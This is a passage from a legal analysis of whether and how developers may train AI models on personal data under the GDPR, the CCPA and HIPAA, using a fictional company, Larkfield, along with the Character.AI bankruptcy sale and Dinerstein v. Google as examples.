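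The draft scraping guidelines of 2026 confirm that purpose limitation applies to scraping. On legitimate interest, they go further than the opinion. According to Reed Smith, the board accepts developing an AI model as an interest even before the developer has decided on a precise end use. Slaughter and May add that the developer should then describe the objective, for example whether it is commercial or scientific, and whether it serves the developer or a third party.

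A company's interest is the benefit it hopes to gain, and its purpose is what it will do with the data to gain it. A company may have a real interest in owning a general model and still describe its purpose too loosely. Even so, it would be strange for the board to accept this interest and then hold that no developer could state a valid purpose for pursuing it. The likely outcome is a standard like the CNIL's.

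#### The critics

*Assessment of the first draft*, a March 2026 analysis of the Digital Omnibus by the European Digital Rights network (EDRi), argues that training cannot be a purpose in its own right. On this view, people train a system in order to use it for something, so the purpose of the training is the purpose of the system. Treating training as a separate purpose lets a developer postpone deciding what the data will be used for, which purpose limitation was meant to settle at the start.

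EDRi's argument is convincing for a system with a known use, and the CNIL takes much the same view. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer doesn't yet know all the uses. Taken literally, the argument would bar anyone from training such a model on personal data in the EU. Some critics would accept that result, but the EDPB clearly does not.

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier focus on reuse of the trained model rather than the training data. A developer can lawfully train a model, even on anonymous data, and someone else can then use it to score insurance risks or screen job applicants. Purpose limitation does not cover this reuse if the model contains no personal data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that whoever trains a model should have to define its purpose, and that the law should restrict the model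 to that purpose.

Their proposal addresses a weakness in the CNIL's standard. Readers can learn from a list of capabilities what a model can do, but not how people will use it. The woman who posted about her epilepsy might learn that Larkfield's model can "classify text" without knowing that an employer may use it to sort job applications. Restricting the model would protect both her and the applicants, whose data were never in the training set.

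The restriction would be hard to write. If Larkfield may declare "general assistance with text" as the model's purpose, the rule excludes almost nothing, but if it must name each use in advance, it cannot sell a general-purpose model. The restriction would also be hard to enforce once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. A company that uses the model on job applicants' data is already a controller with its own duties towards them. A list of forbidden uses that binds every later holder of the model might be a workable compromise. This would need new legislation, because the GDPR restricts the processing of personal data, not the use of models as such.

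### The presumption in favour of research

Reusing personal data for scientific research is exempt from the compatibility test if the controller adopts appropriate safeguards, because Article 5(1)(b) does not treat such reuse as incompatible with the original purpose. The exemption also covers transfers. According to the EDPB, if Larkfield gave its posts to a university linguist, neither of them would need to apply the five factors.

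Larkfield and the linguist would still need a legal basis. If they relied on legitimate interest, their research aim would carry significant weight in the balancing test. For sensitive data, they would also need an exception under Article 9. Some member states add their own conditions for health data.

A developer of commercial models may be able to claim this exemption, since Recital 159 says that research should be interpreted broadly to include "technological development and demonstration" and privately funded work. The EDPB accepts that companies can do research and profit from it, but only "genuinely scientific" work qualifies. The draft guidelines set out six factors. An activity that meets all six is presumed to be research. Otherwise, the controller has to show why it should count.

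In one of the board's examples, a fictional start-up, GSPM AI, works with a university to study bias in generative AI models, and the board concludes that this is research. The last column of the table applies the same factors to Larkfield's plan.

| Factor | Start-up's study of bias | Larkfield's commercial training |
|---|---|---|
| Methodical and systematic approach | Funder requires established scientific methods | Partly, as engineers also test systematically |
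| Ethical standards | University ethics board reviews the project | No independent review |
| Verifiability and transparency | Peer-reviewed paper | Results stay mostly secret |
| Autonomy and independence | Qualified researchers choose questions and methods | Managers set the goals |
| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Yes, and the company may also use the results commercially | Mainly sales |
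| Potential to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways | Not discussed separately | Possible |

Larkfield would probably fail the six-factor test for research. It resembles another of the board's examples, a retailer that analyses customers' purchases to plan its marketing, which the board does not regard as research. privacyworld.blog takes the same view of commercial model training in general, but only in passing, in a discussion of the duty to inform people. A legal analysis on LexBlog also reads the six factors as narrowing what can count as research. The guidelines could still change, since the consultation on them ended only on 25 June 2026.

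Large AI laboratories are harder to classify than Larkfield. Many employ well-qualified researchers and publish some of their methods. Such a laboratory could reasonably claim the exemption for a study of how models learn rare languages, for example. It would have more trouble claiming it for the training run behind its main product, particularly if it keeps the data and results private.

A company also can't easily train a model as research and then sell it. The EDPB applies the compatibility test again when a controller collects data for research and later uses them for something else. But in the GSPM AI example, the board lets the company exploit the results of its study. A finding about bias is clearly a result. If the result is the trained model itself, the two rules point to different answers, and the right one may depend on whether the model still contains personal data.

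### A definition of research in the Digital Omnibus

The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add a definition as Article 4(38), covering "any research which can also support innovation, such as technological development and demonstration". The research would have to contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, aim to contribute to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. Research that also serves a commercial interest could still qualify.

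A developer would find this definition easier to meet than the EDPB's six factors. It requires neither independent researchers nor verifiable results, and almost any new model applies existing knowledge in a novel way. Larkfield's main obstacle would be showing that it aims at society's wellbeing, which companies can easily claim.

The Commission also wanted Article 5(1)(b) to treat research as compatible with the original purpose "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)". This would change little for genuine research, because the EDPB already reads the present text this way. The definition of research matters more because it would determine who benefits.

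#### The Council

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (20 February 2026) dropped the definition of research, according to EDRi. It added a passage to the preamble under which whether work counts as research should depend on its objective characteristics and not only on what the controller declares. EDRi welcomed the deletion, warning that a wider definition would let companies present commercial reuse of data, including AI development, as research.

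EDRi also concluded that the February text would again subject research to the ordinary compatibility test. That seems mistaken, because the text's preamble still describes the Article 6(4) assessment as unnecessary for research, as long as the controller respects purpose limitation and adopts safeguards.

The position that the governments adopted in October appears to restore a definition of research. Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, welcomed the progress in the Council's mandate in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* of 27 November, but asked for further changes to the definition. It wants the law to define research by its methods, regardless of its expected contribution to innovation. That would make it harder to pass off product development as research, and would protect basic research that has no foreseeable application.

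According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor support a single, clear definition in their joint opinion but recommend changes.

#### Parliament

*What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) reports that the two members leading the file in Parliament disagree on how to define scientific research. Their joint June draft left the Commission's definition largely in place. Since then, Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, has proposed a version that follows the OECD's template for research and development. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, has proposed one that removes the sentence on commercial interests and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest.

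Other members have proposed amendments that mention AI explicitly. Several would confirm that developing, training and testing AI systems can count as research if the general conditions are met. Others, from parties on the far left and far right, would exclude AI development and training altogether. Wyber, who writes for a group that represents researchers, universities and libraries, points out that an exclusion would conflict with the Commission's efforts to attract AI researchers to Europe.

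The exclusion would also be too broad, because it could rule out projects like the EDPB's study of bias if they involved training a model. The amendments confirming AI's status would change less than they seem to, because each case would still depend on the general conditions. Kaljurand's requirement that work be autonomous and in the public interest would do more to keep out commercial training, though it might also exclude good research inside companies.

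### How long to keep a corpus

Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, the principle of storage limitation, allows a controller to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require. After training, developers may still need the corpus to investigate a fault, to show a regulator what they used or to train again without one person's text. Each of these reasons can justify keeping a copy for a definite time. Keeping it because it might be useful for future models is much harder to justify, because that reason has no end date and isn't tied to a particular model.

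Controllers can keep data after the original purpose has ended if they use them solely for research. According to the EDPB, storage for unspecified future research does not qualify. The EDPB expects controllers to name at least an area of research, to have projects that are reasonably foreseeable, and to review regularly whether they still need the data and whether they could anonymise or pseudonymise them.

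A commercial developer should not have more freedom than a university. Larkfield could reasonably keep its filtered training set until it has trained and tested the next planned version of its model, with a fixed date for review, and delete the unfiltered copies as soon as the filtering has worked. Deleting its copies of the forum posts would do Larkfield little harm, because the posts remain on the forum and it can copy them again when needed. The new copy will leave out whatever members have deleted in the meantime. By contrast, once Larkfield has answered a chatbot user and she no longer needs her chat history, training may be the only reason left to keep her conversations, so a decision not to train on them would normally mean deleting them.

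## Training on Californians' text under the CCPA

The CCPA's duties of notice, proportionality and choice apply only to personal information, which leaves out most of Larkfield's forum.

### Public posts and the scraping amendment

The CCPA's exception for public text covers what people post about themselves, government records, information from widely distributed media, and truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public concern.

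The exception for publicly available information depends on how the text became public, not on how the business obtained it, so a business whose crawler ignores a site's terms can still rely on it. Private messages that a thief posted online fall outside the exception because nobody lawfully made them public. Posts that a member shared only with a closed group should fall outside it too.

In 2024 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan tried to narrow the exception. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of her bill, *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), the 10 June version provided that information gathered from websites by "automated mass data extraction techniques" was not publicly available. Any Californian's blog in a web crawl would have become personal information for whoever crawled it. Bauer-Kahan argued that developers train models on scraped pages and that the models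 can then reveal people's details to strangers.

A coalition of industry associations replied that public information does not become private because of the way someone reads it, and that the change would violate the First Amendment. They had a point about the drafting, since a post copied by hand would have counted as public information but the same post copied by a crawler would not. A legislator could answer that collecting a billion posts has effects that reading one does not. Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove the scraping provision, so it never came to a vote.

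Mahoney (2024), the privacy agency's deputy director for policy, called the edits to the definition that were left by July "non-substantive" in the memo *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*. The enacted law kept the old exception without a carve-out for scraping, and added that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it.

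Because the CCPA has an exception for publicly available information, a blogger in Fresno has no right under it to keep a developer from training on her public posts, while a blogger in Lyon can at least object under the GDPR. The exception may not cover conclusions that a company draws about the Fresno blogger from her posts.

### Notice at collection

Larkfield's 10 million chatbot conversations are private, so the CCPA's duties apply to those of its Californian users. Larkfield must give them a notice at or before the point where it collects their text. Under CPPA's regulations, the notice must state:

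- the categories of personal information, including sensitive ones;
- the purposes of collecting and using them;
- whether the business sells or shares each category;
- how long it will keep each category, or how it decides.

A link to the privacy policy counts as notice only if it leads directly to the relevant passage. A business that gives no notice may not collect the information.

The notice duty mostly benefits users. A business that does not collect information directly from a person owes that person no notice unless it sells or shares the information. The brother whose sister asks the chatbot about his rehab will get no notice from Larkfield, and someone whose non-public text a developer obtained from a third party will get none from that developer.

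### What users would expect

Notice alone does not make a use lawful. Section 7002 of the regulations explains how to apply the CCPA's tests of expectation, compatibility and proportionality.

A user's expectations depend on five factors, and the results for Larkfield's conversations are mixed. The user's *relationship* with Larkfield is that of a customer who wants an answer. The *type and amount* of information weigh against Larkfield, because people tell a chatbot about debts and illnesses at length. The *source* is the user herself. She expects Larkfield to use her words for the chatbot but, as in a similar example in the regulations, may not expect it to use them for a different product. *Disclosures* count for more when they are specific and prominent, so a pop-up about training shapes expectations more than a line in a policy. The last factor is whether the *involvement of other companies*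 is apparent to the user, and a later buyer of the logs would not be.

When a business wants to use personal information for another purpose, it compares that purpose with what people expected when it collected the information. The regulations describe a strong link between the two when a business repairs errors in a service the customer requested, and a weak link when it uses files from a cloud storage service to develop unrelated facial recognition.

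Fine-tuning the same chatbot resembles the repair, particularly when Larkfield uses conversations in which the chatbot gave a bad answer. Training a general model for sale to insurers and recruiters is much closer to the facial recognition example. The results for Larkfield are probably these:

| Use of the conversations | Fresh consent needed? |
|---|---|
| Correcting faults in the same chatbot | No |
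| Fine-tuning the same chatbot after a prominent notice | Probably not |
| Fine-tuning it on logs from 2020, when Larkfield promised only to answer users | Probably |
| Training a general model for other companies | Probably |
| Licensing the logs to another developer | Probably, and users can also opt out |

The regulations do not mention chatbots, and no court has settled how section 7002 applies to them. The claim that everyone now expects training on chats is stronger for new chats than for old ones, as with the forum posts under the GDPR.

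The CCPA also requires proportionality, so Larkfield must consider the minimum information it needs, the possible harm to consumers and the safeguards against that harm. If its experiment showed that quality stops improving at 2 million conversations, it would have as much trouble justifying the other 8 million under the CCPA as under the GDPR. The requirement applies even when people have consented, so their consent does not entitle Larkfield to keep everything.

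The brother in rehab is again the hardest case, because section 7002 refers to the expectations of the consumers whose information a business processes, and he has no relationship with Larkfield. Read literally, the rule could require his consent even for training the same chatbot, so here too Larkfield would have to remove the details that identify him.

#### What counts as consent

Where California requires consent, its standard is close to the GDPR's, so accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up is not enough.

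The regulations also cover the design of the consent screen. Refusing may not take longer than agreeing, so a banner that offers only "Accept All" and "More Information" fails, as does one with a more prominent "yes" button. If the design impairs people's choice, the business has not legally obtained consent, whatever it intended. Larkfield therefore could not treat a user's failure to switch off a setting as consent to train its general model on their text.

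### Licensing a corpus

A consumer can tell a business to stop selling or sharing her personal information, and the business must normally provide a link on its homepage for doing so. A business that trains its own model on the logs is not selling them, so this right does not cover that training.

Licensing the logs to another developer is usually a sale. Payment need not be in money, because the statute also counts "other valuable consideration", which could include free access to the resulting model. The parties cannot avoid this by calling the developer a service provider if it trains a model for its own business. They could treat it as one if it built a model only for Larkfield and kept nothing else.

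The rule is stricter for children. A business that knows a consumer is under 16 may not sell her information without her consent, or a parent's consent if she is under 13. A business that deliberately ignores a consumer's age is treated as knowing it. Another 2024 bill, AB 2877, would have required similar consent before a business trained AI on the information of consumers under 16, but it did not become law.

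For old archives, the most important rule may be that a business cannot sell personal information it collected while it had no opt-out notice posted, unless the consumer consents. A business need not post the notice if it states that it does not sell personal information, but the rule still applies if it later decides to sell. Suppose Larkfield posts its first notice in March 2027, holds 1.5 million earlier conversations with Californians, and emails those users for permission. If people who wrote 5% of the conversations agree, Larkfield can license those 75,000 conversations and must leave out the rest.

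### Improving a product with a client's text

The CCPA exempts the hospital's clinical notes, but Larkfield might also run customer-service chat for a Californian shop. As the shop's service provider, it may use the chats to improve the service it gives the shop, even if the contract doesn't mention that use, but it may not use them to serve anyone else.

The regulations illustrate the limit with two examples. An email marketing firm may study how one client's customers react to its messages and offer the improved service to every client, but it may not use that client's mailing list for another client. A shipping company may use the addresses its clients provide to identify faulty ones, but it may not compile the addresses and sell them to data brokers.

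A model fine-tuned on the shop's chats could fall on either the permitted or the prohibited side of those examples. If it learns to handle refunds politely, Larkfield can argue that it is offering all its clients a better service. If it can repeat a customer's complaint and address to another client's users, Larkfield has come close to passing on the list. Removing personal details before training would make the argument much safer, since the regulations let Larkfield use what it learns from one client's data to serve others, but not share the data itself.

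Using the chats to train a separate general-purpose model would be harder to defend, because the permission covers the services Larkfield provides to the shop. The contract must also forbid Larkfield from combining the shop's information with information from other sources, except where the rules expressly allow it. Lawyers could disagree about whether the permission to improve a service allows combining many clients' chats into one training set.

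### The right to limit sensitive information

Californians can also tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive personal information. This includes information that reveals religious beliefs, ethnic origin or immigration status, information that a business collects and analyses about health or sex life, and the contents of messages not intended for the business. A message to Larkfield's chatbot is not in the last group, but an email that a user pastes into the chat might be. The current regulations add all personal information of consumers the business knows are under 16.

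The right to limit the use of sensitive personal information would rarely stop a business from training on what a user told its chatbot about her epilepsy. A business does not have to offer the right when it uses the information to improve a service that it owns or controls, provided the use is necessary and proportionate. The right also does not cover information that a business processes without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer. Fine-tuning a chatbot normally fits both exceptions.

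She could use the right if Larkfield searched its logs for people who seemed ill and marked their profiles. Larkfield would then have 15 business days to stop. It is less clear whether she could use the right to stop Larkfield from licensing the logs. Improving another company's model does not fit the first exception, but Larkfield could still argue that nobody was trying to learn anything about her.

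### Risk assessments and automated decisions

Since January 2026, a business must carry out a risk assessment before it starts certain activities, including processing personal information to train technology that recognises faces or emotions, or that makes significant decisions about people without real human involvement. Significant decisions concern jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. The rule also covers a developer that only permits others to use its technology in this way, or advertises that use. If Larkfield's terms let employers use its model to reject applicants without human review, Larkfield must assess the risks of the training.

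A business must also assess any sale of personal information and almost any processing of sensitive information, and these broader triggers cover more developers. Larkfield could argue that training on a sentence about epilepsy does not analyse anyone's health. It could not make a similar argument about conversations that reveal religion or immigration status, and 10 million conversations will include many of those.

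In the assessment, the business weighs the risks to privacy against the benefits to consumers, itself and the public. "To improve our services" is too generic a purpose. Larkfield would have to name a specific one, such as giving fewer wrong answers to questions in Spanish, and explain why it needs the personal information to achieve that. Under the rules, the goal is to restrict or prohibit the processing if the risks outweigh the benefits, but the business makes that judgment itself.

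If training began before 2026 and continues, the business has until the end of 2027 to assess it. By April 2028, businesses must send the agency a summary and a sworn confirmation covering their assessments from 2026 and 2027. The agency and the attorney general can require a business to submit a full report within 30 days.

The rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027 to businesses that were already using such technology. An employer that lets Larkfield's model reject applicants must tell them beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A person counts as involved in the decision only if they understand the model's output, review it and have the authority to change the result. The applicants have these rights, but the people whose conversations trained the model do not.

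The March 2024 draft of the rules would have let consumers opt out of having their information used to train automated decision technology in certain situations, according to Mahoney, and would have required risk assessments for large language models trained on personal information. The final rules have no general opt-out from training and do not single out language models. A developer that keeps its logs in-house and stays away from significant decisions can avoid the risk-assessment requirement for training, though the one for sensitive information probably still applies.

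### Publishing a summary of the training data

Another 2024 law, AB 2013, requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems that Californians can use. It is separate from the CCPA and has no revenue threshold. It took effect in January 2026 and covers systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022.

The documentation must contain a high-level summary of the datasets. The summary must cover, among other things, their sources or owners, the types and approximate number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, whether they include copyrighted material, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal information as the CCPA defines it.

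The definition in that last item weakens the disclosure. A developer that trained only on public blogs could truthfully say that its data contain no personal information, even though the blogs name thousands of people. Larkfield would have to say that its data do, because they include chatbot conversations. A person could not learn from either answer whether her own text is in the data.

xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued California in federal court in December 2025. It argued that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates the First Amendment. High-level summaries should rarely expose a secret, but a list of sources can tell competitors a good deal, so how much detail the state demands will matter.

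### Enforcement so far

Consumers cannot sue a company under the CCPA for training on their text, because the private right to sue covers only certain data breaches. Only the state's privacy agency and attorney general can enforce the rest of the law, and neither appears to have brought a case over training a language model.

The closest precedent is the $1.55 million settlement with the health publisher Healthline that California's attorney general announced in July 2025. He alleged, among other things, that Healthline had shared with advertisers article titles that suggested a reader's diagnosis, using them for a purpose readers would not expect. The same reasoning would apply to chat logs, which reveal more than an article's title.

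Bonta's best-known action against an AI company rested on laws other than the CCPA and did not concern training on users' text. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) demanded in January that xAI stop the creation and distribution of sexual deepfakes and child abuse material.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many users treated them as friends, partners or therapists. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Jones (2026) wrote in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the assets on offer included the company's models, training datasets and users' private conversations.

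On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated the day before, as the opening bidder for the app and the chats, at $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made Character.AI name the investment firm behind the bidder, Octave Advisors.

#### The contract and the objection

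Character.AI's signed sale contract required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The company's promises in the contract about privacy and age checks expired at closing, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules for the period afterwards. An earlier template had left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

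Forty-two attorneys general objected to a planned sale of Character.AI's assets, including users' chats. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), there were more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them belonging to registered minors. The chats would be sold with IP addresses and other metadata. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), a blog report on the objection, the data also included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Oregon's justice department added that a buyer would have no duty to honour requests to delete the data, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

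#### The price

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and certain legal claims.

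The whole bid comes to roughly $1.70 for each of the 18.9 million US accounts left after excluding registered minors. The bid also covers the app, the brand, the models and any accounts abroad, so it does not show what the chats alone are worth. A bid in a hurried auction is also a poor guide to what a rich AI developer would pay for the chats.

The company said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. This is a real concession, but the transfer may still include the data of a 15-year-old who gave her age as 20.

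#### How the CCPA treats the transfer

Character.AI says the deal is not a sale of user data to a data buyer, because the buyer will keep the service running and users will keep their chat histories. The distinction matters under the CCPA, because a business does not "sell" personal information when it transfers the information as an asset in a merger or bankruptcy and the recipient takes control of all or part of the business.

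The exclusion matters because the company's privacy policy had told users that it did not sell personal information, according to the attorneys general. If the company relied on that statement and posted no opt-out notice, it could not have sold Californians' chats to a data broker or a model developer without their consent. Selling the whole platform avoids the question of whether it needed that consent.

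The exclusion requires the new owner to use the information consistently with the CCPA and to give prominent notice before using it in a way materially different from what the company promised at collection. Training an unrelated model on the old chats would also have to comply with section 7002 and would probably need consent. Since 2025, AB 1824 has also required a buyer to respect choices that consumers had already made with the seller, such as an opt-out. Oregon's warning about deletion requests is therefore overstated for Californians if the CCPA binds the buyer.

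The CCPA may not bind this buyer at first. A company formed in November 2026 has no revenue from the preceding year, so it would not qualify as a "business" on that basis. Taking over the accounts would meet the threshold of 100,000 consumers only if it counts as "buying" their information, and the CCPA is unclear on whether a transfer that is not a sale can still count as buying.

#### What the court can add

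Federal bankruptcy law also restricts the sale of customers' information when a company's privacy policy forbids passing it to outsiders. Before a sale that violates the policy, an independent ombudsman must review it and the court must approve it. The court must also find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws, so someone could oppose it by showing that it would violate the CCPA. Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous", according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026).

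Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the judge first encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman and later ordered one. States raised similar objections in *Chrome Holding Co* (2025), a case about the genetic testing company 23andMe, and a Missouri court had to consider whether bankruptcy law overrides state limits on transferring personal data. The 23andMe sale went ahead.

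Jones wants the Delaware court to pause the sale of the chats and the models until it knows whether the company had a right to collect the data behind them. The two would be hard to separate if the models learned from the chats, and a long pause could leave nothing worth selling. A more modest order could require the buyer to honour deletion requests and past opt-outs, and bar it from training new products on old chats without consent. That would close the gap left by the CCPA's thresholds and protect users in states with no comparable law. The court has scheduled its hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

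## Training on medical records under HIPAA

Larkfield's 200,000 clinical notes fall under HIPAA, not the CCPA. HIPAA requires permission for every use of PHI, so Larkfield cannot start training and wait for objections. But once the notes are properly de-identified, whoever holds them may train on them for any purpose that other laws allow.

### When training is part of running a hospital

A covered entity may use PHI for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without asking the patient, according to J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* (2026), a compliance publisher's copy of the regulation. The regulation does not mention machine learning, so whether training counts as one of these uses depends on who trains the model and why.

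Training a model on last year's notes is hard to call treatment, which means the care that providers give or coordinate for a patient. It fits better under health care operations, which include quality improvement, business management and customer service, according to eCFR's *Definitions*. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own discharge summaries so its doctors spend less time writing them can reasonably call this quality improvement. The definition also mentions "training programs", but these are programmes for students and staff.

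To count as health care operations, an activity must be the covered entity's own and relate to its work as a provider or insurer, so a vendor building a product for other customers does not qualify. A quality study also does not qualify if its main purpose is to obtain generalisable knowledge.

HIPAA defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A hospital that trains a model to help its own doctors is running its operations, but it is doing research if it trains the same model on the same notes to find out whether such models prevent errors in hospitals generally. Many projects have both aims, and the hospital has to decide which is the main one. A vendor that keeps its results secret would struggle to claim that its training is either operations or research.

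### Authorisation and waiver

Research on PHI normally needs each patient's written authorisation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the form must describe the information and each purpose for using or disclosing it, say who may disclose and receive it, and give an expiry date or event. For research, the expiry can be "none". A hospital may not refuse treatment to someone who won't sign, unless the treatment is part of the study. Patients can revoke an authorisation in writing, but this does not undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it.

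A hospital rarely has current contact details for everyone in a decade of notes. An institutional review board (a committee that reviews research on people) or a separate privacy board can therefore waive the authorisation if three conditions hold:

- the use poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy, with plans to protect the identifiers and to destroy them as early as possible, and written assurances that nobody will reuse the PHI, apart from narrow exceptions;
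- the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver;
- they could not practicably do it without the PHI.

A company can sponsor such a study, because the source of funding does not matter. The assurance against reuse is the harder condition for a developer to meet, because a company that hopes to use the notes in its next product cannot honestly give it.

Under a special HIPAA rule, the notes a therapist keeps separately on counselling sessions need the patient's authorisation for nearly every use, including most of a hospital's own operations. Another rule lets researchers use dead patients' records without authorisation if they state that they need the records and will study only people who have died. HIPAA protects these records for 50 years after death, while the GDPR covers only living people's data.

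### Using no more than the purpose needs

When a hospital uses PHI for its operations or for research under a waiver, it must make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The limit does not apply to disclosures for treatment or to uses that patients have authorised. Under eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a covered entity may not use an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it.

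This rule fits badly with the usual way of building a training set, which is to export everything and filter later. A hospital that wants help with discharge summaries can justify using old summaries and the notes that doctors drew on, but it would have trouble justifying billing correspondence. When a contractor or researcher asks for the data, the hospital may accept their word that they need it if that is reasonable, so much depends on whether anyone at the hospital questions the request.

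### What a contractor may do with the notes

A business associate may use PHI only as its contract or the law allows. With two exceptions, the contract may not permit anything that the hospital could not do itself. Vendors have tried to justify product development under both exceptions.

A contract may let the vendor use PHI for its own "proper management and administration". The law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out in 2014 that the regulation does not define these terms and that HHS had published little guidance on them. They should not cover improving the vendor's software just because a vendor could call that part of managing its business. Almost anything a company does for profit would then count as administration, and the limits on contractors would mean little. Checking logs to find out why the software crashed seems a safer example of a permitted use.

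The contract may also permit "data aggregation", which means combining PHI from several clients for analyses that relate to those clients' own operations. Comparing infection rates across 20 hospitals clearly qualifies. It is debatable whether training one model on the hospitals' notes for their own use does. Selling that model to another hospital or to an insurer falls outside the definition.

HHS explains in *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate* that de-identifying PHI is itself a use of PHI, so a contractor may do it only if its agreement with the hospital authorises it. The contractor may then use the de-identified data for any purpose, subject to other laws. The regulation expressly lets a hospital give a contractor PHI to de-identify, even if the hospital will never use the result. Whether a vendor may build products from a hospital's notes can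 therefore depend on a single clause in a services contract that patients do not normally see.

### The ban on selling PHI

A covered entity or business associate may not sell PHI unless the patient signs an authorisation that mentions the payment. The regulation defines a sale as a disclosure for which the discloser receives remuneration, directly or indirectly, from the recipient. The exceptions include payments to a contractor for its services and research where the fee covers only the cost of preparing and sending the data.

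"Indirectly" covers more than cash. If Larkfield offered the hospital 30% off its summarising service in return for permission to train a commercial model on the identified notes, the hospital would be disclosing PHI for a benefit, which looks like a sale. Larkfield could lawfully offer the same discount for de-identified notes because the ban applies only to PHI, so hospitals have a financial reason to de-identify.

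### Dinerstein v. Google

The best-known lawsuit over such an arrangement ended without a ruling on whether the data transfer was lawful. In 2017 the University of Chicago and Google began a project to predict patients' health needs, such as readmission to hospital. According to the district court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, the university gave Google the "de-identified" records of all adults treated at its hospital from January 2010 to June 2016. The agreement limited Google to specified research and barred it from trying to identify anyone, according to Justia's *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023).

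Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient in June 2015, sued on behalf of the patients. He alleged that the hospital had improperly sold the records and that Google could identify the patients by combining the records with its other data, according to Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023). HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so he brought claims under state law, including breach of contract, consumer fraud and intrusion upon seclusion.

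The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the case in July 2023 because Dinerstein lacked standing, meaning he had not alleged the kind of injury a federal court can remedy (Illinois State Bar Association, *Dinerstein v. Google*, 2023). Google had received the records without identifying details (Bloomberg Law, *Google's AI Health Predictions Project Beats Privacy Challenge*, 2023).

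The decision is a narrower win for privacy compliance officers than Morgan Lewis suggested in calling it a major one, because a court that finds no standing does not decide whether the defendant followed the rules. Still, a patient whose notes trained a model has little chance of winning in federal court until she can show that somebody identified her, and she would probably never find out. Enforcement is therefore mostly up to HHS and the state attorneys general.

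### Health conversations with consumer chatbots

HIPAA usually does not cover health conversations with consumer chatbots, even if a patient pastes in her whole discharge summary, because the chatbot's maker is not working for her hospital.

The rules are different if her neurologist pastes the summary into his own consumer account, because HIPAA binds him. He may not give PHI to a software company for this kind of help without a business associate agreement, which consumer accounts do not normally include.

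Outside HIPAA, the FTC can act against unfair and deceptive practices, and it enforces a Health Breach Notification Rule for companies that offer personal health records. These companies must tell users and the agency when someone obtains identifiable health information without the user's authorisation, including when the company itself shares it. The rule applies to records that can draw on several sources, so it is more likely to cover a chatbot connected to a hospital portal and a fitness tracker than one that only reads what people type. It deals with disclosure, so it doesn't prevent a company from training on its own logs.

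Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force since 2024, requires companies to get consent before collecting health data beyond what is necessary for the product the consumer requested, and it lets consumers sue. It is hard to argue that a company needs to train its next model to answer a question about epilepsy. Few other states have a comparable law, and chatbot users in California rely mainly on the CCPA.

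In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, where users can connect their medical records and wellness apps, and said that it would not train its foundation models on conversations there. Anthropic introduced similar connections for Claude that month and said that it does not train on users' health data. These promises go further than federal law requires, and breaking them could be a deceptive practice. OpenAI's promise applies only to the separate health area. If a user asks about her seizures in an ordinary chat, the default allows training on that conversation unless she has opted out.

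### Safe Harbor

A hospital or vendor can de-identify notes in two ways. The simpler one, called Safe Harbor, requires it to remove 18 types of identifier relating to patients, their relatives, their employers and members of their households:

- names;
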